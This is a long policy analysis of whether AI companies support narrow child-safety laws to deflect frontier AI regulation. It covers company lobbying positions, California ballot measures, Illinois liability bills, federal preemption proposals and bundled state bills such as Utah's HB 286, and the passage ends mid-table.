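In Malhotra's experiments, activists and officials put less pressure on an industry after it made a modest promise. An AI company could try to get the same result by supporting a modest law. Leicht suspected in 2025 that AI companies were doing this with child safety. Tobacco companies' youth programmes and Facebook's support for FOSTA, an American law against online sex trafficking, have raised similar suspicions.

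### When a concession pays

Let c be what a narrow law would cost a company and C what a frontier law would cost it. The frontier law has a probability p₀ of passing without the narrow law and p₁ with it. The company gains from the narrow law if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × C

Suppose a frontier law would cost an AI company $1 billion, a narrow law would cost it $50 million, and passing the narrow law would cut the chance of a frontier law from 30% to 22%. The company's expected cost is $300 million without the narrow law and $270 million with it, so the narrow law saves it $30 million. If the chance of a frontier law falls only to 25%, the company breaks even. If the narrow law instead raises the chance to 35%, the expected cost is $400 million, and the company no longer has a reason to support the narrow law as a way to avoid a frontier law.

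These figures are invented, and nobody has measured p₀ − p₁. But under the formula, deflection pays only when the frontier law would be expensive. If that law would cost a company $200 million, cutting its chance of passing by eight percentage points is worth $16 million, far less than the narrow law costs. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company that already has one may have little reason to deflect it. The company would have much more reason to deflect a law like SB 1047, or strict liability for catastrophes.

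Endorsing a bill is also worth less than having it pass. SB 1119 passed the California Senate 39–0, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, well before OpenAI wrote to the governor in support. If OpenAI's letter raised the bill's chance of becoming law from 90% to 95%, the letter would be worth a twentieth of the $30 million, or $1.5 million. A company can gain more by bargaining over the text. If a bill will almost certainly pass and the company's support persuades legislators to cut its compliance costs from $50 million to $40 million, the expected saving is nearly $10 million.

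### Where the companies stood

OpenAI's position has changed the most. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. It did not endorse SB 53 before it passed, but welcomed the law afterwards. In December 2025 it supported New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Hochul agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

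By September 2026 OpenAI was backing four California AI bills and asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The four were SB 1119, the two auditing bills and a bill on screening for biological threats.

Anthropic has supported frontier rules more consistently. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after the legislature made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a campaign group that favours AI safeguards. Child-safety laws place little burden on it because it doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude.

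Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act and opposed SB 1047. Both also backed AB 1043, the 2025 California law that requires operating systems and app stores to tell apps a user's age bracket. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* quotes a Google executive calling AB 1043 a "thoughtful approach". Meta described SB 53 as a positive step after Newsom signed it. Microsoft supported the Take It Down Act and KOSA, and in 2023 it proposed licensing for highly capable models, but it has said less about the state frontier bills.

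The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 and helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes state AI rules. The network campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. *The Shell Game*, a hostile account by Maio, puts the network's funding at $125 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another major donor. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) responded that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, and that no outside group spoke for it.

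| | Harm-specific bills | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported AB 1043 and SB 1119; opposed AB 1064; praised SB 243 once signed | Opposed SB 1047; supported Illinois's SB 3444, then the stricter SB 315 |
| Anthropic | Supported Illinois's SB 3261, which also covered harm to children | Qualified support for SB 1047 after amendments; supported SB 53 and SB 315; opposed SB 3444 |
| Meta | Supported Take It Down Act and AB 1043 | Opposed SB 1047; welcomed SB 53 once signed |
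| Google | Supported Take It Down Act and AB 1043 | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Microsoft | Supported Take It Down Act and KOSA | Proposed licensing in 2023; little public comment on state bills |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Funds a start-up group that opposed SB 1119 | Opposed SB 1047; funds Leading the Future |
| Trade groups (TechNet, CCIA, California Chamber of Commerce) | Opposed AB 1064 and the July 2026 version of SB 1119 | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 |

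In 2024, Meta and Google accepted a deepfake law and fought a frontier one, roughly as Leicht's theory predicts. The pattern was much weaker by 2026, because OpenAI supported child-safety and frontier bills in the same year. A company's own statements may also overstate its support for a bill, since it can praise the bill while a trade group it helps fund opposes it.

### The rival ballot measures

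The best evidence of a company offering a weak law in place of a strong one comes from child safety. OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064, according to *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. A week after Newsom vetoed the bill, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Voters could have made the measure law without the legislature or the governor.

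OpenAI filed a competing measure on 5 December 2025 (Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*). CalMatters (2026) reported that it largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's version added bans on the AI systems that children could use. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. If voters had approved both but given OpenAI's more votes, its milder rules would have become law even though a majority had also voted for the tougher ones.

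Voters never faced that choice. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age checks, limits on content for minors and independent audits reported to the attorney general, and banned advertising targeted at children. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that companies would also have needed parental consent to share children's data.

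OpenAI pledged $10 million. According to Gizmodo, the San Francisco Standard found that the company had "entirely funded" the coalition behind the measure, and that some child-safety groups had given their support without knowing this. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children, turned down an invitation after learning of OpenAI's role. He told the Standard that AI companies shouldn't write their own rules on children, Futurism reported.

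In March a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the protections were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. Another critic, quoted by LAist, thought OpenAI wanted to make the rules hard to change, because the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to amend them. Other advocates speculated that the company feared an outright ban on children's use of chatbots. The two-thirds requirement would have protected OpenAI against later chatbot rules but would not have stopped legislators from passing a separate frontier law by an ordinary majority.

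OpenAI and Common Sense put the initiative on hold, and legislators built SB 1119 on its framework. If OpenAI had hoped to prevent regulation, the plan partly backfired. OpenAI had publicly accepted age checks, risk assessments and audits, so it was awkward for the company to oppose a bill that required them. Children Now, an advocacy group that had criticised the initiative's loopholes, supported the bill.

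OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter on 28 August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, including the audits. OpenAI also defended letting ChatGPT remember teenagers' earlier conversations, which SB 1119 turns off by default, and said there would be chances to "improve key provisions" later. The same day, legislators amended the bill to narrow the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman had any part in the amendment.

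### The Illinois liability bill

OpenAI's interest in limiting lawsuits is clearer in Illinois. SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports.

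Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out an inexpensive safeguard, and someone uses its model to make a virus that kills 500 people. Ordinary negligence law would let the victims' families argue that a careful company would have added the safeguard. Under SB 3444, they would have to show that the developer acted recklessly, which usually means it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that had published its documents and was merely careless would owe them nothing.

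Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports. Weil, the law professor who wants stronger liability for near misses, told Munis that OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that courts usually hold companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind.

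In May OpenAI disavowed the liability shield and, with Anthropic, endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Experts had already told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI may have given up little by changing its position. Still, SB 315 is a serious bill that requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and takes effect in January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones (Daily Herald).

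SB 3444 also suggests that the concession may be a weak frontier law rather than the narrow laws in Leicht's theory. A company worried about catastrophic liability can support a weak frontier law that deals with the same subject and includes the protection it wants, so it doesn't need a deepfake law to distract legislators. Hagmann's experiments are consistent with this, because the nudge reduced support for a tax only when both addressed the same problem.

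### What an endorsement proves

A company could support a child-safety law to deflect frontier regulation, but it could also have other motives. The simplest is that it agrees with the law or already does most of what the law requires. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with protections that under-18s can't switch off, ten days before it endorsed SB 1119. Complying with the law would cost a company in that position little, so it could support the law without expecting any effect on frontier regulation.

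A company might even profit if the law forces its competitors to spend as much as it does, as the baseline statute that Ball favours would. The cost would fall more heavily on small companies. Ball warned that the joint ballot measure seemed to cover start-ups making coding tools for businesses. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group funded by Andreessen Horowitz, objected that SB 1119's audits and risk assessments would cost start-ups disproportionately.

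Companies' motives for supporting AB 1043 are hard to infer. Meta has long wanted app stores to handle age checks, and the law gives much of that work to Apple and Google, so Meta's support fits the theory that companies favour burdens on their rivals. But Google supported the law too. It may have accepted the burden to avoid stricter app-store laws like those in Utah and Texas. AB 1043 relies on the age a parent enters when setting up a device and doesn't require proof.

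Age checks also help a company sell to adults, a benefit unrelated to catastrophic risk. A company that can tell adults from children can relax its rules for adults with less risk of scandal. The day after the AB 1064 veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults as OpenAI introduced age-gating more fully.

There is better direct evidence that reputation is a motive. Obsolete reports that when The New York Times asked about Leading the Future, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had "proposed some of the strongest kids' safety regulations in the country". OpenAI was using its child-safety record to answer criticism of a campaign against state AI rules, which is close to what Leicht feared. The remark was meant to improve OpenAI's image, but it doesn't show that any legislator became less interested in frontier law. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child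 Safety Blueprint* (2026) dismissed a set of OpenAI proposals as half-measures to "quiet public outrage".

Legal exposure may matter more than any of these reasons. OpenAI supported a liability shield in Illinois, and critics said its California ballot measure with Common Sense Media would make it harder for families to sue. The measure would also have required independent audits, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. The company seems more willing to accept audits and published plans than large damages awards. That would be rational, since audits are easier to budget for than unpredictable jury awards.

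OpenAI also insisted in its letter on SB 1119 that "AI is not social media". The distinction matters for liability. The day Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed a law under which large social media platforms that injure a child through lack of ordinary care can owe statutory damages, which are set by law regardless of the size of the loss. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) gives the amount as $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages if that is more. SB 1119 lets a harmed child recover damages but sets no such minimum. A company might reasonably welcome a chatbot law if it feared that legislators would otherwise treat chatbots like social media.

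The same scepticism should apply to companies that endorse frontier laws. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so the law probably required little change from it while binding less careful competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. OpenAI has another reason to support similar frontier laws across states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it calls the states' growing agreement "reverse federalism" and hopes the shared rules will become a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the template used by California, New York and Illinois is already effectively a national standard. A company could also support uniform rules in the hope that Congress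 will eventually replace state laws with them.

### Narrow bills that companies fought

Companies often oppose narrow laws, which they would rarely do if they saw these laws as an easy way to avoid frontier regulation. Tech companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the first half of 2025 lobbying against Californian AI bills, according to an advocacy group cited in AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. They fought AB 1064 hard. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed KOSA and sued to block California's design code for children. xAI is suing over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

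The deflection theory can explain some of this opposition, because it predicts that companies will support narrow laws only when they are cheap. AB 1064 might have forced companies to exclude minors, so its cost could have exceeded anything they stood to gain. SB 243 was much milder. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed heavy industry pressure, while OpenAI praised it. But companies would support and oppose the same bills if they considered only each bill's cost and never thought about frontier law.

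A better test would be a company that supported a narrow law costing it more than it could gain in reputation or legal protection, while opposing a frontier bill in the same legislature. Internal evidence, such as a memo recommending a child-safety law as a way to stop a frontier bill, would be even better. OpenAI's letter on SB 1119 does not mention frontier regulation.

TechNet came closer to using a narrow law to resist a broader one. It objected to SB 1119, arguing that SB 243 was "still being implemented" and that legislators had no evidence yet on whether it worked. It also complained that SB 1119 would bring back the independent audits that legislators had removed from SB 243 after industry lobbying. SB 1119 was stronger than SB 243, but it was also about children. Legislators passed it anyway, with the audits in it.

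## Child protections offered in exchange for blocking state AI laws

California's legislators could overrule TechNet because SB 243 did not limit what they passed next. Congress can impose such a limit because the US Constitution lets a valid federal law displace state law (*preemption*). One bill in Congress could therefore give children new protections and also make SB 53 unenforceable.

Trading child protections for a ban on state AI laws is the most direct way for a narrow law to replace a frontier one. Suppose Congress passes a bill that requires platforms to protect children and bars states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Once it takes effect, California can no longer make OpenAI publish a safety framework. This effect is easier to detect than a pressure-valve effect because the preemption clause is in the bill's text, and researchers don't have to measure what voters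 want.

This supports the substitute claim only if senators passed the bill's block on state laws because they got child protections in return. In that case, the protections caused California to lose its frontier law, SB 53. If senators would have blocked state laws anyway, the protections had no effect on SB 53.

What Congress puts in SB 53's place also matters. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, distinguishes preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not create a federal standard. A developer might face tougher rules under preemption but might face no frontier law during a moratorium.

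### The moratorium that failed in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version instead used federal broadband money to pressure states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a campaign group, warned that both versions threatened state laws on children's online safety as well as frontier bills such as New York's RAISE Act. California had not yet passed SB 53 or SB 243, and the House version would have made both unenforceable.

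Senators Cruz and Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted state child-safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so SB 243 might have survived, but the exemption did not cover SB 53. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as KOSA. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

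Concern about children therefore helped defeat a moratorium that would have blocked SB 53. This supports the stepping-stone claim. But Blackburn objected partly because Congress had not yet passed a children's law. If KOSA had already been in force, she would have had one fewer stated reason to oppose the moratorium, and a narrow law like KOSA would have made it easier to block frontier laws.

The vote doesn't show how many senators cared mainly about children. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. Many other groups also had reasons to oppose the moratorium. For example, a Senate Commerce Committee list of threatened laws included bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis.

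### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws except those on child safety.

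That exemption covered only the proposed legislation, so it did not stop the task force from suing over SB 243, though a suicide protocol for teenagers would have been an unattractive first target.

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This ban would rule out most of SB 53. The White House also opposed state penalties on developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

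The framework would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A ban on possessing such images, regardless of who made them or how, would clearly qualify. SB 243 might not, because it applies only to companion chatbots.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would block some state AI laws and set federal rules for frontier AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would exempt general laws, court-made remedies such as negligence, and laws that cover a model once it is in use.

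"Development" in the draft includes training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. SB 53's safety frameworks govern those decisions, so the draft would stop California from enforcing them. SB 53's rules on reporting incidents with released models are harder to classify. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override Illinois's frontier law, but the draft's text suggests it would. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes a document in which the office of Trahan, one of the sponsors, wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

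SB 243 would mostly survive, because its crisis referrals and disclosures happen while people use the chatbot. FPF thought a law on how companies offer chatbots would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to training or testing before release. SB 1119, which California passed that September, would be more likely to be blocked because it requires a risk assessment before release. A court would have to decide whether that rule regulates the chatbot as a product or the development of the model inside it.

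In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and, unlike under SB 53, hire federally licensed auditors. The first audit would be due within a year, then another every six months, but the audit section would also expire after three years. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, audits would be due by about March and September of 2028 and 2029. The requirement would lapse in March 2030 unless Congress renewed it. California could start enforcing SB 53 again at that point.

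In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it preempted too much. ARI president Brad Carson told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling.

### The Blackburn package

Six days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, details emerged of an explicit exchange. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Blackburn was leading the work on the text, and free-speech groups objected.

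In 2025, Blackburn had demanded that Congress pass laws such as KOSA before blocking state laws, and the package offered KOSA in the same deal as the block. Of the events in this history, the package best fits the claim that child safety laws replace frontier AI regulation. None of the three measures deals with biological weapons or loss of control, so the block could have made SB 53 unenforceable with no federal frontier law in its place. The final text might have avoided this, since Blackburn's March draft had included duties for frontier developers. Without a text, it is also unclear whether the block would have exempted SB 243.

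Congress had not passed the package by early December 2026, though the Senate Commerce Committee had approved KOSA separately.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced a narrower bill developed from the June draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let states keep laws on "the protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems", such as those covering self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. SB 243's protections for minors would clearly survive, and SB 1119 would be much less likely to be blocked than under the June draft.

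The FRONTIER Act's effect on SB 53 is less clear. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the sponsors matched preemption to the functions the Act would take over. If "new" means passed after the Act, SB 53 would stay in force. If it means going beyond the federal duties, California would lose most of SB 53 but keep its protection for employees who raise concerns, which falls outside the three areas. This preemption clause has no expiry date.

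Read literally, the clause might even allow a state law stronger than SB 53. For example, a state might be able to impose a duty to take reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, because that duty is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. A court could still strike down such a law for conflicting with the federal scheme.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power SB 53 does not give California. An initial order would normally last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals possible. A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could face ten years in prison. Preemption could therefore replace a light state law with a much tougher federal one.

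| Proposal | SB 53 | SB 243 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn version, 2025 | No exemption for five years | Exempt unless too burdensome | Blackburn withdrew |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force, but at risk of a federal lawsuit | In force; exemption covers only proposed legislation | Signed, but can't override state law by itself |
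| White House framework, March 2026 | Mostly blocked | Unclear | Not enacted |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Mostly blocked for three years | Mostly survives | Replaced by later versions |
| Blackburn package, June 2026 | Probably blocked for three years | Unclear | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Protections for minors survive | Stalled in the House; sponsors revised it |
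| Senate draft, September 2026 | Partly blocked | No reported effect | Talks stalled; no published text |

### How child safety competed for Congress's time

Before a bill reaches the Senate floor, a committee normally amends it and votes on it in a session called a markup. Cruz cancelled the AI bill's markup before the August recess to focus on child safety, so in this case children's legislation took committee time from a frontier AI bill.

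The lost session probably mattered less than the disagreements that followed, since senators who couldn't agree on a bill in September would probably not have agreed on one in July. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the next week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, differences over how far it should go had reappeared (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). According to Stan, the negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, but that without bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

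Trump's opposition was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Some senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which skips a committee vote but fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on 16 September with a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate evidently had time for uncontroversial bills,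 so child safety can't explain why Warner's AI bill failed.

The House also moved faster on children's bills. It passed its children's package in June, while Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The children's bills may have used up the available time, or they may simply have been easier to pass.

### The new Congress

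The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending there. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's chair said in September that the bill would no longer advance. Its sponsors have since released a revised outline that would require developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue to undergo outside evaluations. Every unpassed bill expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters of KOSA, preemption or frontier rules will have to start again.

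The Democrats who take control then have said more about who should handle AI than about preemption. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not taken a position, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper had asked the leadership candidates to put AI safety on their first-day agenda.

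Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate. If Trump still wants to block state laws, he could demand preemption in return for signing a frontier bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

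### Did the exemptions help?

Exempting child-safety laws from preemption could also have helped frontier regulation. If states can keep passing laws on chatbots and children, their legislators and attorneys general keep gaining experience with AI companies. SB 1119 and New York's second chatbot law both passed after the 2025 executive order promised not to seek preemption of child-safety laws. But Illinois enacted its frontier law in the same period, with no such promise for frontier laws, so the exemption may not have made much difference.

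Exempting child-safety laws from preemption could strengthen or weaken the coalition against it. Congress would be conceding that states have a legitimate role in regulating AI, which opponents of preemption could cite. But child-safety groups would have less reason to defend SB 53, because they would keep the laws they care about even if Congress preempted the others.

The groups that spoke about the June draft did not split in this way. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause, partly because states had done more on child safety. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety" laws, among others. Her claim overstates the effect on SB 243 but is a reasonable worry about SB 1119's testing before release. Both groups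 have interests beyond child safety, so a better test would be whether a group that works only for children still opposed preemption after Congress clearly exempted laws protecting children.

Even with a well-drafted exemption for child protections, preemption would limit how far states could build on those laws to regulate frontier AI. If the FRONTIER Act passed and courts read its preemption clause broadly, California could require an audit of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal 15-year-old, but not of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

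## One statute for present harms and catastrophic risk, or separate ones

Most of the federal proposals treat chatbot rules and frontier rules separately, so that Congress can keep one and block the other. Some state legislators have tried to combine them. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* counted bills that did so in at least four states in 2026.

*Bundling* means addressing present harms and catastrophic risks in the same statute or legislative package. A legislator who is unsure about rules on biological weapons may still vote for a bill that also protects children, because voting against it would be hard to explain to parents. The provisions can also share definitions, and one agency can receive reports of both kinds of incident, such as a suicidal teenager or an escaped AI agent.

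A bill that covers both present harms and catastrophic risk gives anyone who dislikes either half a reason to oppose all of it, and a sponsor under pressure can give up one half to save the other. If the bill passes and a court later strikes down one half, the court has to decide whether the other can stand. That usually depends on whether the remaining half works by itself and whether the legislature would have passed it alone. Drafters often add a severability clause to ask judges to keep whatever is valid.

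Suppose a child-safety bill has an 80% chance of passing by itself, a frontier bill has a 30% chance, and a bill that combines them has a 50% chance. Combining them lowers the chance of passing child-safety rules by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of passing frontier rules by 20. But if negotiators remove the frontier rules half the time the combined bill passes, those rules have only a 25% chance of becoming law, which is worse than the 30% for a separate bill. These figures are invented, but several states have shown how easily frontier rules can be removed from a combined bill.

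### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) is a revised text of the bill from later that month and uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

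In both plans, the developer explains how it assesses and reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The public safety plan also covers the theft of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Developers would have reported both kinds of incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and the office would have recommended changes to the law every year. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

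The bundled bill would have required developers to report to the state any incident in which a chatbot's behaviour towards a child would count as recklessly causing injury or severe distress if a human had done it. California's SB 243 requires only a yearly count of crisis referrals. The bill's frontier provisions were also broader than SB 53 in places. They counted a loss of control as an incident if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face hack might have qualified.

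The shared definitions also left a gap, because only large frontier developers needed a child protection plan. Character Technologies, whose chatbot Sewell Setzer used, would almost certainly have been exempt. The bundled bills in Illinois and Tennessee avoided this problem by also covering large chatbot providers. Fiefia had a separate bill for companion apps, HB 438, and told Deseret News (2026) that both bills "come from the same place".

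### How it failed

The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode backed HB 286. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* cites a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported making AI developers adopt protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". The survey asked about both aims in one question, so we can't tell how many voters wanted the protocols for critical risks. An opinion piece in Deseret News cites a more useful survey from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. It found that more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies to face serious liability if their systems badly damaged infrastructure or were used to cause serious harm.

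A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously in late January. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, officials had also told Fiefia that no change would satisfy them.

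The White House never explained its objection in public. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said it had raised national security concerns but didn't say what they were (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). An unnamed official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it couldn't protect children (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore objected that it would shape a general technology, whereas Utah's earlier laws had dealt with particular products. Governor Spencer Cox made a similar distinction in defending the state's right to regulate, saying that developing a model to compete with China was different from selling sexualised chatbots to children.

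The House majority leader had the bill set aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate, said the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill.

Utah's combined bill and its separate bill on companion chatbots, HB 438, both failed. HB 438 passed the House 68–1 and then lost in the Senate, 12–15, on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute's *Companion Chatbot Safety Act*. The comparison suggests that bundling hurt in the House, where the narrow bill got a vote and the combined one didn't. But a child protection plan in its own bill might still have failed in the Senate, as HB 438 did.

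Utah therefore gained no law from either approach in 2026, but the delay may be short. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote and has since won the seat. By September Cox was asking Congress for whistleblower protections and mandatory safety reports, both of which HB 286 had contained (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026).

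### What happened to the other bundles

Tennessee's version had "Public Safety and Child Protection" in its title. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Republican state senator Ken Yager, told a committee on 7 April that he had amended it at the White House's suggestion. Yager said the bill no longer regulated companies just for being frontier developers, but "only chatbots". The sponsor of Nebraska's bill made a similar change after White House officials spoke to legislators there.

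In February the White House called Utah's entire bill unfixable. Two months later it suggested amendments to Tennessee's bill that left chatbot rules in place. This is the best evidence that its objection was to the frontier half.

| State | Child-safety half | Frontier half |
|---|---|---|
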